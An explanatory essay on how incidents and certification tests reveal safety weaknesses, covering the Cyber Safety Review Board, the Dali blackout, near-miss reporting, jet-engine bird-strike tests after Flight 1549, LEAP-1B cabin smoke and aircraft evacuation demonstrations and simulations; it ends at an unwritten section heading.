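In 2022 the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major cyber incidents in roughly the way the NTSB investigates accidents. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes the board's three completed reviews. One dealt with a flaw in Log4j, a free logging program built into a huge number of products. Another covered Lapsus$, a hacking group that broke into large companies using simple methods. That review recommended phishing-resistant logins and better security at phone companies.

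The third review had the most visible effect. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into Microsoft's email service and stole tens of thousands of emails from US government accounts. The board concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion and criticised its security culture. Microsoft's chief executive then told all staff to choose security over any conflicting priority. Greene considers this a major success, but he helped create the board and later worked on it, and an instruction to staff does not show that fewer attacks succeed. As often happens with software, Microsoft also could not establish how the hackers had obtained the digital key that let them in, partly because it no longer had the relevant logs.

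The board had much weaker powers than aviation accident investigators:

- Federal law makes the NTSB responsible for investigating civil aircraft accidents. The board chose its own cases under vague criteria.
- NTSB investigators can inspect wreckage, take parts away for testing and subpoena records. The board could not compel anyone to cooperate.
- The NTSB has permanent investigators. The board's members had other jobs, and many had to withdraw from reviews because of their ties to the companies involved.

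Neither the NTSB nor the Cyber Safety Review Board can force anyone to adopt its recommendations, although the Transportation Department has to respond to the NTSB's within 90 days. The NTSB is independent of the agencies it may criticise, while the cyber board reported to the Secretary of Homeland Security through the head of CISA, the federal cyber defence agency. Greene calls this reporting line perhaps the biggest mistake in the board's design. Companies that needed CISA's help during an attack worried that it would pass what they said to the board. He recommends moving the board's staff elsewhere and giving it a limited power to demand evidence.

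In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all 15 of the board's members, who were in the middle of a fourth review, on a Chinese intrusion into US phone networks (Krebs on Security, 2025). By September the administration had appointed no replacements, though it had kept the order that created the board. In November 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of both parties in Congress had proposed a new board that would also cover AI.

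### What an incident can reveal

The best argument for learning from incidents is that the threat is real, so nobody has to wonder whether a stand-in imitated it well enough. The threat may also be one that nobody would have thought to stage. A well-known example is US Airways Flight 1549, which landed in the Hudson River in 2009 after hitting a flock of geese.

The Dali accident is another example. Investigators set up the ship's electrical system as it had been on the night of the accident. The power failed two days later, and again a few days after that. Engineers eventually found a loose wire. Its label covered part of the metal tip and kept the wire from going all the way into its socket. When they pushed the wire in, the circuit breaker closed normally, and when they pulled it out, the ship blacked out just as it had in the accident. The investigation was in effect a very well-informed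 test, but investigators knew what to test only because the accident had happened.

The blackout also showed how several weaknesses combined. The loss of power stopped a cooling pump, and the engine was set to shut down when that happened. The crew had left some breakers in manual mode, so restoring low-voltage power took 58 seconds instead of 10. The emergency generator took 70 seconds to connect, against a limit of 45. Then the power failed again because the pump the crew was using to supply fuel to the generators could not restart itself after a blackout. Someone testing these systems one at a time could have found several of these faults without learning how they would combine at night on a ship within four minutes of a bridge.

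### What the record leaves out

Waiting for incidents means people get hurt before anyone learns anything. By the FAA's count, the five accidents in its table killed 145 people. The record is also incomplete, because nobody writes a long report about a safeguard that worked. An NTSB study published in 2000 found that US airliners had an emergency evacuation every 11 days on average. The FAA doesn't systematically collect data on evacuations, so it can't calculate how often they go wrong. When the inspector general reviewed 40 NTSB reports on evacuations, only seven contained enough information to work out how long people took to get out.

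Even a well-studied accident can have gaps in its record. The Dali's voyage recorder kept recording sound on the bridge during the blackouts, the period investigators most needed to reconstruct. But it stored no data on speed, steering or position, because the part that recorded them had no backup power.

It is also hard to say how much each cause contributed. The NTSB concluded that automatic breakers would have given the crew more time, but it did not claim that they would have saved the bridge. Police stopped traffic in time because they happened to be there already for the roadworks, so their success is weak evidence of how quickly anyone could close a bridge on an ordinary night.

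The next accident may also have a different cause. The NTSB examined 328 cases between 2002 and 2023 in which large ocean-going ships hit US bridges. Loss of power or propulsion played a part in 15, and steering problems in another three. More common causes included misjudged clearances, poor manoeuvring, currents and wind. Perfect wiring on every ship would prevent only a small share of these collisions, which is why the NTSB also wanted bridge owners to protect their bridges.

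A change meant to prevent a repeat of the last accident can make a different one more likely. After the Titanic sank, concern about lifeboats led many shipowners to add more. The Eastland, an excursion ship that already had a history of instability, took on extra boats and rafts, and their weight high on the ship made it less stable. Soon afterward, in July 1915, it rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people.

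### Near misses

A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, can expose the same weakness as an accident. While the Dali was in port the day before the collision, its generators lost fuel pressure because a pump failed to restart after a blackout. The crew restarted it by hand and kept preparing to leave. The NTSB did not think the blackouts in port made the ship unfit to sail, but the same pump's failure to restart caused the second blackout on the way to the bridge.

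Near misses are useful only if the people who need to know hear about them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

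The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to that failure. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts look for hazards, remove details that could identify the reporter and send out alerts. The FAA will generally waive the penalty for an accidental rule violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected more than two million reports, far more than the number of accidents that investigators could ever study.

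CHIRP Maritime, a confidential programme run by a British charity, has done similar work for seafarers since 2003. Its staff can raise a problem with a ship's managers if the reporter agrees. They also publish anonymised accounts for other crews. But CHIRP can't offer immunity, and a sailor on a short contract may worry that a complaint will prevent them from getting another.

The main weakness of both systems is that people choose what to report. Pilots have a good reason to report a mistake that might get them penalised, and less reason to report one that nobody else would notice. The number of reports can therefore be misleading. Suppose that crews have 1,000 near misses in a year and report 5% of them, giving 50 reports. The next year, after a campaign to encourage reporting, they have 700 near misses and report 10%, giving 70. Reports have gone up by 40% while near misses have fallen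 by 30%. NASA warns users of its database about this. Fifty genuine reports of separate events show that at least 50 such events took place, but not how many more did.

People also can't report what they don't notice. The Dali's loose wire set off no alarm before the breaker opened, so the crew had nothing to report until the lights went out.

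## Firing birds into jet engines

Before a new type of jet engine enters service on an airliner, regulators require the manufacturer to run one on a test stand and fire birds into it to find out whether it can survive a bird strike. This is the plainest form of challenge test. Reichel's *US Airways Flight 1549 Ditching on the Hudson River* dates the first US standards for it to 1974. In January 2009, two engines of a type that had passed every required test ingested geese over New York, and both lost nearly all their thrust.

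How much thrust an engine loses when it takes in a bird depends largely on where the bird goes. Most airliners use turbofans, in which a large fan at the front pushes most of the air through a duct around the engine's core. The rest of the air enters the core, where a compressor squeezes it, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas turns the fan. According to NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), a bird that hits the outer part of the fan may bend or break blades, but the engine can typically keep running at lower thrust. A bird that enters the core can leave the engine producing almost no thrust.

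### Heavy birds and flocks

The current US rule is section 33.76 of Title 14 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Bird ingestion*). The weight and number of birds fired depend on the area of the engine's inlet at its narrowest point. The table compares today's tests for engines the size of Flight 1549's, with an inlet of about 2 square metres, and for the largest engines, with inlets of 4.5 square metres or more.

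| Test | Birds, Flight 1549 size | Birds, largest engines | Engine setting | Bird speed | What the engine must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single large bird | One of 6 lb | One of 8 lb | Full takeoff power | 200 knots | Fail safely; it may lose all thrust |
| Medium flock | One of 2.5 lb, four of 1.5 lb | Four of 2.5 lb | Full takeoff power | Most damaging speed in normal flight up to 1,500 feet | Lose no more than 25% of its thrust; run for 20 minutes |
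| Large flocking bird | None | One of 5.5 lb | Fan speed for 90% of takeoff power | 200 knots | Keep at least 50% of takeoff thrust for 14 minutes; run for 20 |
| Core test in climb | One of 2.5 lb | One of 2.5 lb | Lowest fan speed in climb | 261 knots | Run for 20 minutes, 13 of them at 50% thrust or more |

The single large bird test is the only bird test in which the engine is allowed to stop working. FAA's *Bird Ingestion Certification Standards* (2023), a guide for manufacturers, confirms that a complete loss of thrust is acceptable. But the engine must not burn out of control, throw fragments through its casing, break loose from the aircraft or become impossible to shut down. A manufacturer can skip this test by showing that another test, in which a fan blade comes off at speed, is harder on the engine.

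In the other tests the engine has to keep producing thrust, because a flock can hit all of an airliner's engines at once. A single bird can hit only one, and the airliner can fly without it. In the medium-flock test, all the birds arrive within about a second. The gunners aim the largest at the core and the next at the most vulnerable exposed spot on the fan blades, and spread the rest over the front of the engine. Nobody may touch the throttle for two minutes. The engine then runs for another 18 minutes at various lower settings, much as it would if the crew turned back to land. It fails the test if thrust stays below the limit for more than three seconds.

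Manufacturers can use artificial birds if the FAA accepts that they match a real bird's mass, shape, density and effect on the engine. The guns also need checking, because a gun close to the inlet can disturb the airflow and make the engine less stable than it would be in flight.

A manufacturer normally needs to pass each test only once. Engineers use calculations and tests of individual parts to find the speed and aiming point that would do the most damage, then try to hit that point at that speed. If the engine survives, it should also survive milder strikes, provided the engineers have found the worst case. If they chose the strike at random, a single pass would rule out only failure rates above 95%, by the formula behind the rule of three.

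### Flight 1549

US Airways Flight 1549 left LaGuardia Airport on 15 January 2009 with 155 people on board. Less than two minutes later, at about 2,800 feet, the Airbus A320 flew into a flock of Canada geese. Each engine took in at least two geese weighing about 8 pounds each, and at least one goose entered each engine's core. The geese that entered the cores broke guide vanes at the entrance to the compressor, and the pieces caused further damage inside. The crew landed on the Hudson River. Everyone survived, but five people were seriously injured.

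The engine type had a good test record. As NTSB recounts, it had survived:

- seven birds of 1.5 pounds, two of them aimed at the core, in a test reported in 1992
- one bird of 4 pounds, aimed at the fan and away from the core, also reported in 1992
- birds of 2.5 pounds in five tests in 1993, which the French authorities had added and after which the engine had to run for 20 minutes
- two more birds of 1.5 pounds in 1996, fired into the core after the manufacturer redesigned it.

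The heaviest bird used to test the core therefore weighed less than a third as much as a goose. The test with the 4-pound bird required only a safe shutdown. The engines over New York met that standard, since their fans stayed in one piece and, as Reichel notes, both engines shut down safely. But a safe shutdown is enough only if another engine is still working.

The tests had mostly used either one heavy bird or several light ones, but Canada geese are heavy and fly in flocks. The FAA added a test for large flocking birds in 2007, but it did not apply to these engines because they were too old and their inlets were too small. Even if it had applied, the test would not have helped much, because the bird is fired at the outer half of the fan blades and misses the core.

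The NTSB did not conclude that engines should be able to withstand ingesting geese. Industry and the FAA told its investigators that a core strong enough to survive an 8-pound bird would be impractically heavy and perform worse. A screen over the inlet would add an estimated 1,000 pounds or more per engine, and it could ice up, or break off and do more damage than the bird. Airports try to keep birds away, but the geese were about 4.5 miles from the runway, well outside the area that LaGuardia's bird control programme covered.

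The accident also exposed a weakness in the testing of another safeguard, the aircraft's ability to land on water. Airbus had based its case on more than 200 tests with scale models of two other aircraft of similar shape. The criteria assumed that the engines were working, which left out the most likely reason for an airliner to land on water, and that the aircraft came down at 3.5 feet per second. Flight 1549 had no useful thrust and hit the water at 12.5 feet per second. The average pressure on the fuselage was about twice the calculated value, and the underside of the tail gave way and let in water, which made the rear slide-rafts unusable. Later simulations indicated that pilots without engine power could rarely be expected to meet all of Airbus's conditions.

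The crew's checklist had a similar problem. Airbus had written it for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, where pilots have time to work through three pages. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines whose flames had never gone out. The NTSB attributed the good outcome largely to luck, including calm water, good visibility, an experienced crew and nearby boats.

### Hard on the fan, easy on the core

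Besides the weight of the birds, the bird test had a less obvious flaw in its power setting. The medium-flock test takes place at full takeoff power, when the fan turns fastest. This is probably the worst case for the fan blades, because they hit the bird with the most energy, but not necessarily for the rest of the engine.

A test with a fast fan and the relatively low airspeeds of takeoff is close to the best case for the core. The fan blades slice the bird and fling the pieces outward, towards the duct that bypasses the core. A faster fan flings the pieces harder, and at lower airspeeds they stay on the blade longer and travel further out. Much of the bird therefore misses the core, even when the gunners aim for it.

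In a climb, pilots usually reduce power and the aircraft speeds up, and both changes send more of the bird into the core. The fans on Flight 1549 were turning at about 82% of full speed. Fan blades had also become wider since the FAA wrote the medium-flock test. A bird stays on a wider blade for longer, so the same test had presumably become easier on the core.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) letter to the FAA asked for the test to use the lowest fan speed expected in a climb. It did not claim that the engines would have survived at a higher fan speed, since the geese were far larger than any bird used in the tests. But the accident led investigators to examine the test, and they found a weakness that also applied to the smaller birds it was supposed to cover.

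### Fourteen years to a new test

The FAA's new test took effect on 5 June 2023, more than 14 years after the accident. A working group of regulators and manufacturers reported in February 2015, and the FAA published a proposal in July 2018. This was slow even for a rule prompted by an accident, but an earlier revision took longer. The NTSB asked for tougher bird tests in 1976, after birds wrecked an engine on another airliner, and the FAA made a major revision, which it described as partly a response, in 2000.

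The FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023) describes a test in which the manufacturer sets the fan to the lowest speed expected when climbing through 3,000 feet and fires one medium bird at the engine at 261 knots. The manufacturer aims for the point that sends the most bird material into the core. Thrust may fall below half of takeoff thrust for the first minute, as long as moving the throttle can bring it back. The engine then has to run at no less than half of takeoff thrust for 13 minutes, followed by six minutes at lower settings.

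Some engines may throw all bird material away from the core even in a climb. These engines face a different test, at 209 knots and with the fan turning at the still lower speed used on approach to landing. To qualify for it, the manufacturer has to show by testing or a validated calculation that no bird material would enter the core. Under the FAA's guide, the manufacturer has to do the climb test if the ordinary medium-flock test leaves even a single feather in the core, or a trace of tissue that glows under ultraviolet light.

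General Electric, which makes engines for many airliners, argued that finding bird remains in the core after the full-power test was enough to show that the core had been properly tested. The FAA disagreed. A bird that hits the inlet lip or the cone at the fan's center also leaves traces in the core, and nobody can measure how much of it went in. The remains show that some of the bird reached the core, but a few feathers are a much milder test than most of a bird.

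General Electric also wanted an exemption for engines with the largest inlets, because industry data for 1999 to 2009 showed no case of a bird in the core of such an engine causing a loss of power. The FAA replied that aircraft with these engines had made fewer than 2 million flights a year, compared with 12 to 20 million for engines the size of Flight 1549's. It did not think this was enough to show the largest engines were safe. Even the number of flights overstates the evidence, because only flights on which a bird entered the core tested whether the core could withstand one.

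The expected benefits were not much larger than the costs. The FAA estimated benefits of $73.7 million and costs of $64.0 million over 27 years, with future sums discounted at 7% a year. At a 3% discount rate, the estimates were $121.6 million and $85.4 million. The costs include about $800 a year in extra fuel for each aircraft, because stronger engine parts weigh more. At the 7% rate, the net benefit would disappear if costs were about 15% higher than estimated. General Electric complained that the first version of the analysis left out the cost of developing engines that could pass, and the FAA revised it.

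The new test still leaves a good deal out:

- It uses one medium bird, so no engine has to show that its core can survive several birds in a climb.
- No test sends a large flocking bird into the core, and engines with inlets smaller than 2.5 square metres don't face large flocking birds at all.
- It applies only to engines whose makers sought certification after the rule took effect. Older designs are exempt, including the LEAP, which powers the Boeing 737 MAX and many Airbus A320neos. General Electric put LEAP production at nearly 3,000 engines a year.

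The NTSB had asked the FAA to consider testing smaller engines with large flocking birds and including the core. The working group answered that the climb test already involves a similar amount of energy. This is true for the smallest large flocking bird. Kinetic energy is proportional to weight times speed squared, so a 2.5-pound bird at 261 knots has about 6% more energy than a 4-pound bird at 200 knots. The NTSB accepted the working group's answer, partly because the new test would make cores sturdier. But an 8-pound goose at the speed of Flight 1549 had about 2.7 times the energy of the bird in the climb test, so an engine that passes the new test could very well fail as that flight's engines did.

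### A safeguard that let in smoke

The LEAP-1B, the version of the engine on the 737 MAX, has a separate safeguard to protect the aircraft. If a bird breaks a fan blade, the unbalanced fan can shake the aircraft violently. A load reduction device then disconnects the fan from the rest of the engine, so less vibration reaches the airframe. The device is purely mechanical, and the pilots don't have to do anything.

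Birds set off the device on two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023. On 5 March, a bird went into the right engine of an aircraft leaving Havana, and vapour filled the passenger cabin. On 20 December, an eagle hit the left engine of Flight 554 as it left New Orleans, and smoke filled the cockpit. AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Warns of Smoke Risk on Boeing 737 MAX* reports that investigators found the device had dislodged tubes carrying oil to a bearing area in both cases. The oil got into the hot compressor ahead of the openings that supply air to the cabin and cockpit, so the aircraft's air system carried the smoke inside.

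The New Orleans pilots estimated that their cockpit was full of smoke within five seconds. According to NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026), the first officer could not clearly see the captain beside him. The captain could barely read his instruments and thought he might have to fly using only the display projected in front of his eyes. The smoke began to clear quickly when the first officer pulled the engine fire switch, a step on the checklist for engine damage. They landed with all 139 people unhurt, but they had daylight and good weather. The captain thought it would have been extremely challenging at night or in cloud.

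CFM International, the joint venture that makes the engine, told FlightGlobal that such devices had been in wide use for more than 20 years and had "operated as designed". This seems right as far as the fan is concerned. On both flights, the device would have passed a test that checked only whether it disconnected a damaged fan.

Whether a certification test would catch the smoke depends on what the testers have to look for. The US engine rules count poisonous cabin air among the hazards that a bird strike must not cause, but only when there is enough to incapacitate people. That definition excludes smoke that hides the instruments but leaves the pilots conscious, although such smoke could bring down an aircraft close to the ground. The engine is also tested on a stand with no cockpit attached, so nobody would see smoke filling the cockpit.

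The NTSB's *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* (AIR-25-03, June 2025) called for a comprehensive evaluation of the device's unintended effects on the other LEAP models. Regulators were to find out whether these related engines, made for Airbus and the Chinese manufacturer COMAC, could fill a cabin with smoke in the same way. The request came nine years after the LEAP-1B received its US and European certification in 2016. EASA, the European regulator, said that the device had never activated in service on the Airbus A320neo family. That is reassuring about how often birds trigger the device on those aircraft, but it doesn't show what happens to the oil when they do.

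Incident reporting was also slow. Southwest did not have to notify the NTSB about the New Orleans flight because the rules cover engine debris and fires, and this incident involved oil and smoke. The NTSB opened its investigation only after the FAA told it about the case in November 2024, 11 months after the flight.

By then the FAA's own accident investigators had warned that smoke from the left engine could cut visibility in the cockpit to 5 inches within 30 seconds. In October 2024 they urged the agency to make crews switch off at least the left engine's air supply to the cabin for takeoff. An FAA review board declined to require this the following month. Boeing did change its instructions to pilots, and in June 2025 the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation that the FAA ensure airlines told their crews about the problem.

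Pilots had little chance to practise for smoke in the cockpit. Airlines don't have to include it in recurrent training, and when they do, an instructor usually just tells the crew that the cockpit is filling with smoke. The NTSB put smoke-simulating lenses designed for firefighters into the masks of people in a flight simulator, which gave them a better idea of how hard it is to work through a checklist they can hardly see. The official 90-second limit for clearing smoke starts only when the crew begins the emergency procedure, so it leaves out the time they spend finding the right switch.

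In April 2026, the Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit of how the FAA had handled the two flights, concluding that the agency had followed its own policy but needed to assess the risk further. According to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, the auditors found that training simulators did not adequately represent the device or the smoke. They warned that without better FAA guidance, pilots remained "vulnerable" to a repeat of the 2023 incidents.

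The permanent fix is new engine software that closes a valve in the air supply sooner, so that less smoke gets through and the pilots have less to do. Broderick's *NTSB Report Says CFM Leap Safety Fix On Track For First Quarter* reported that Boeing and CFM expected to finish it by 1 April, and the FAA plans to make it mandatory. When the audit came out on 21 April, installation across the fleet was still to come. The trade site FODNews reported that roughly 800 affected aircraft were flying in the US, and the auditors asked the FAA to watch the timetable closely because Boeing was still building more.

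## Evacuating a full aircraft in 90 seconds

Unlike a bird test, an evacuation test requires filling an aircraft with people and getting them out quickly, because the result depends on passengers and crew as much as on doors and slides. The FAA has required airlines to run these demonstrations since 1965 and manufacturers since 1967. The time limit was originally two minutes. The FAA cut it to 90 seconds in 1967, mainly because inflatable slides had improved. The limit therefore reflects what the equipment could do, not necessarily how long people have to escape a fire.

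### How the demonstration works

The rule, section 25.803 of Title 14, covers aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats. The manufacturer has to fill the aircraft to the capacity it wants approved. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix J to Part 25* sets out the conditions:

- The passengers must be in normal health. At least 40% must be female, at least 35% over 50, and at least 15% both. Three of them carry life-size dolls that stand in for infants.
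- Nobody may rehearse or have taken part in a similar demonstration in the previous six months. People who fly or maintain the aircraft for a living can't play passengers.
- It must be nearly dark outside, and only the aircraft's emergency lights may come on.
- One exit from each pair works, and nobody on board knows in advance which. The blocked half represents exits that fire or damage has made unusable.
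- Staff scatter bags, pillows and blankets in the aisles.

The FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012), a guide for manufacturers, suggests putting out about one small bag per row and one pillow or blanket for every two rows. In the test, luggage is therefore an obstacle on the floor, but nobody stops to take a suitcase down from an overhead bin.

The demonstration starts when the normal cabin lights go out. The flight attendants, who are strapped into their seats, have to get up, find out which doors work and send people to them. The pilots are not allowed to help in the cabin. The clock stops when the last person, crew included, has both feet on the ground or on a ramp beside the wing.

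If some people are still on board after 90 seconds, the FAA may approve a smaller number of seats. In its example, a manufacturer that wants 440 seats and gets 420 passengers out in time might receive approval for up to 420. The manufacturer can also try again with different people, but the FAA expects it to find and fix the cause of the failure first. Otherwise, a manufacturer with a marginal aircraft could keep repeating the demonstration until it passed by luck.

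An aircraft needs to pass the evacuation test only once. As with the bird tests, a single pass is weak evidence about the failure rate, but the evacuation test also measures a time, and 70 seconds is much more reassuring than 89.

### The 1991 injury

On 26 October 1991, McDonnell Douglas ran two evacuation demonstrations to get more seats approved on its MD-11 airliner. It failed both, and one participant was left paralysed. Less serious injuries were routine, according to the FAA's *Revision of Emergency Evacuation Demonstration Procedures To Improve Participant Safety* (2004). In 19 demonstrations between 1972 and 1991, 269 of 5,797 participants were hurt, or about 14 per demonstration. Of the 216 injuries from seven demonstrations for which the FAA had details, half were cuts and scrapes and 13 were fractures. In its guide, the FAA tells manufacturers to warn volunteers about the risks,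 including that others may push them out if they stop at the door.

When McDonnell Douglas tried again in December 1992, it replaced the slides with level platforms and gentle ramps, and lit the outside of the aircraft. These changes removed much of the danger, but they also removed the jump onto a steep slide in the dark, which is part of what passengers face in a real evacuation.

The FAA changed the rules for everyone in 2004, 13 years after the injury. Manufacturers may now:

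- allow a little light outside, so that the test director can see trouble and stop the demonstration sooner
- inflate the slides beforehand, because at least two participants had left an aircraft before their slide was ready
- brief participants on safety at the test site.

A manufacturer that inflates the slides early has to account for the time it would have taken to open the doors and inflate them. The FAA estimated the extra cost at about $1,100 per demonstration, compared with a total of $1 million to $2 million.

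Some commenters on the proposal thought it made the test too easy. They argued that slides inflating and doors opening add to the noise and confusion, and that flight attendants should have to open the exits and manage the crowd at the same time. The FAA replied that people left at similar rates whether or not the slides were already inflated, and whether it was daylight or dark. It also required every airline to run a partial demonstration with its own crew before putting a new model into service. The reply is convincing about the volunteers' speed, but darkness may make so little difference to them because they know that nothing is on fire.

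Another commenter wanted the FAA to require whichever combination of exits gave the slowest evacuation. The FAA declined because this would have made the standard stricter, which was not the purpose of the change. Simulations have since shown that the choice of exits greatly affects evacuation time.

### Calculating the time instead

To avoid injuries in the demonstration, a manufacturer can instead combine tests of parts of the evacuation with analysis. The Code of Federal Regulations allows this if the FAA finds that the data are as good as those from a demonstration. The manufacturer might time how long crew members take to open a door and get its slide ready, then measure how quickly people go through. If a door is ready after 12 seconds and one person leaves per second, 78 people can get out through it in 90 seconds. Adding up the numbers for each exit gives a capacity for the aircraft,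 provided that people can get through the aisles to the doors fast enough.

Analysis is cheaper and safer than a demonstration, and it suits an industry in which many new models are variants of old ones. In *FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection*, the Transportation Department's inspector general counted 13 demonstrations by manufacturers in the 1980s. Between 2010 and 2017, manufacturers held only two demonstrations and completed nine analyses. Of the 29 analyses since the 1960s, 19 supported an increase in seating.

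The FAA tells manufacturers to use conservative assumptions, but the auditors found that some had not. One manufacturer used data about 12 years old to show that people could get out through a particular door in time, although its newer data, about three years old, showed that they could not. Another left out the flight attendants' exit times because they had stayed to check the cabin, and this omission made the evacuation look faster. In all, the auditors found 10 models that the FAA had certified using inaccurate data or times that excluded some participants.

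In 2018 the FAA certified an aircraft model partly on the basis of an evacuation demonstration from 1974. Old data can still be accurate, since a door of the same design opens in the same way, but passengers have changed since then. The average American weighed over 30 pounds more in 2016 than in 1960.

### How long real evacuations take

In the 40 investigations that the inspector general reviewed, which covered 2008 to 2018, the seven usable times ranged from 57 seconds to about five minutes. Five of the seven were accidents, and all five took longer than 90 seconds:

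| Flight | People on board | Time | Problems in the evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic International 405, 2015 | 101 | 1 min 48 s | Flight attendants did not hear the signal to evacuate; passengers tried to take bags |
| American 383, 2016 | 170 | 2 min 11 s | Flight attendants could not reach the cockpit; an engine was still running; passengers took bags |
| British Airways 2276, 2015 | 170 | 2 min 32 s | Cabin crew and pilots did not communicate; an engine was still running |
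| US Airways 1549, 2009 | 155 | 3 min | Passengers had not paid attention to the safety briefing and tried to take bags |
| Delta 1086, 2015 | 132 | 5 min | Poor communication between cabin and cockpit; passengers took bags and used phones |

These times don't show that the aircraft would have failed the demonstration. The FAA objected that the test is a benchmark under fixed conditions, and that what matters in an accident is whether people need less time to get out than they have. This is the right comparison, and NIST used it for smoke alarms too. Five minutes may be plenty if nothing is burning, and people who see no danger may not hurry. The seven cases are also a small and unrepresentative sample. They are more useful for identifying problems that the demonstration leaves out, such as a running engine outside the door or a crew that can't reach the pilots.

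Bags are the most familiar of these problems. Crew members in 12 of the 40 investigations said that passengers had taken bags or tried to. Beben, Weed and Breeding (2024) reviewed other evidence for the FAA in *Cabin safety information*. In an NTSB study published in 2000, about half of the 419 passengers who reported having carry-on bags said they had tried to leave with them. In a 2018 British survey, 35% of air passengers said they would take some or all of their belongings even if they were in immediate danger and the crew had told them not to.

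It is much less clear how much bags slow an evacuation. A committee that the FAA set up looked at 292 accidents and incidents and found that 39 involved bags, but Beben and colleagues report that none gave a clear example of a measured delay. This is weak evidence that bags are harmless, because investigators often can't measure how long an evacuation took, let alone how long it would have taken without the bags.

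The NTSB had asked for research on the question in 2018. FAA officials told the auditors that measuring the delay wouldn't be meaningful, since everybody knew about the problem, and that an experiment might injure volunteers. The agency later paid for computer simulations, which avoid the risk of injury.

### Simulating passengers who take their bags

In *Investigating the impact of retrieval of carry-on luggage by passengers*, Galea, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) at the University of Greenwich simulated the evacuation of an aircraft with 180 passengers and five crew in a cabin like that of a Boeing 737 or Airbus A320. They varied how many passengers stopped to get a bag and ran each version 1,000 times with different people in different seats. The percentages below exclude passengers in exit rows, who never stopped for bags.

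| Passengers who stop for a bag | Fastest run | Average | Slowest run | Average number still on board at 90 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 s | 121 s | 139 s | 39 |
| 25% (42 people) | 112 s | 137 s | 200 s | 42 |
| 50% (84 people) | 125 s | 169 s | 228 s | 50 |
| 75% (126 people) | 154 s | 200 s | 272 s | 64 |

The first 42 bag-takers add about 16 seconds on average, and the next 42 add twice as much. The delay also depends on where they sit, which is why a quarter of passengers taking bags can add almost no time in one run and over a minute in another. People at the back, who would be in most danger if a fire entered there, wait longest. Passengers in the last six rows take an average of 99 seconds to get out when nobody stops for a bag, and 159 seconds when 75% of passengers do.

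The size of the delay depends on some rough assumptions. The team took its retrieval times, 5.3 seconds on average, from 51 observations of people getting off ordinary flights. Frightened passengers may be quicker or clumsier. The simulated passengers didn't slow down while carrying their bags, which probably makes the estimated delay too small. But the model has everyone who takes a bag stop in the aisle, and Beben and colleagues point out that people who grab one from under the seat may hardly hold anyone up. The team also had to guess how often passengers could squeeze past someone who had stopped. With 25% taking bags, the average was 139 seconds if nobody could pass and 129 if everybody could, so this guess doesn't change the main result.

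Even without bags, no run finished within 90 seconds. The simulation used a different half of the exits from the certification test, so this result doesn't show that the aircraft should have failed that test. In the certification test, one exit from each pair works, so people can leave from the front, middle and back. Galea and colleagues opened both front doors and the two small exits over the left wing, and closed both rear doors, because such combinations are common in fatal accidents. The simulated passengers also headed for the nearest exit, while participants in a demonstration usually follow the crew's directions to a less crowded one.

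The same team separated these effects in a follow-up for the FAA, *Investigating the Expanded Use of Modelling and Simulation for Evacuation Certifications* (Galea, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), again with 1,000 runs of each version. The times below are for runs in which nobody took bags, and 95% of runs finished within the time in brackets.

| Exits available | Passengers go to the best exit | Passengers go to the nearest exit |
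|---|---|---|
| One from each pair, as in the certification test | 68 s (71 s) | 84 s (90 s) |
| Both at the front, two over the left wing | 89 s (95 s) | 122 s (128 s) |

Under certification conditions, the aircraft's slowest run takes 77 seconds, well within the 90-second limit. Changing the exits adds about 21 seconds to the median and changing the passengers' behaviour adds about 17, but changing both adds 54. When both front doors are open, people can't come through the single aisle fast enough to keep both doors in constant use. When passengers also choose the nearest exit, too many of them queue for the small exits over the wing.

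The simulation may be a little optimistic. Galea and colleagues estimated from real demonstrations that an aircraft of this size would take 76.9 seconds to evacuate. They take this as support for the model because it falls within the simulated range of 62.9 to 77.0 seconds. But it is only 0.1 seconds below the top of that range and about nine seconds slower than the median run.

The results also show that a single demonstration is enough if every evacuation takes less than 77 seconds, because the aircraft will pass whoever is on board. But when passengers chose the nearest of the certification exits, about 5% of runs took 90 seconds or more. A manufacturer running one demonstration under those conditions would pass about 19 times out of 20 and might never learn that the aircraft was marginal.

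### Adding simulations to the test

The tests could be made more realistic in some ways without making them less safe. Galea and colleagues suggest using exits that are commonly available in accidents and making sure half of the cabin crew are fairly inexperienced. They would leave repeated trials, smoke, heavy bags and more elderly or disabled participants out of live tests because of the risk or expense, and use simulations to study some of these instead.

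Their preferred scheme would take a weighted average of the times from the live demonstration and several simulated scenarios. To pass, an aircraft would need both its demonstration time and this average to be below 90 seconds. Regulators could give less weight to simulations they don't yet trust, but an average can hide a bad result. Suppose the demonstration counts for half and the four simulated scenarios in the table share the other half equally. With a demonstration time of 76.9 seconds and the 95% times for the simulations, the average is 86 seconds and the aircraft passes, although three of the four scenarios exceed 90 seconds. The rule for ship designs is stricter because every simulated scenario has to meet the limit.

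The models also need better data from real evacuations. When the inspector general reported in 2020, the FAA had not used computer modelling to certify any aircraft, and it lacked the validated data on accidents and demonstrations that its own model required.

### Do cramped seats slow people down?

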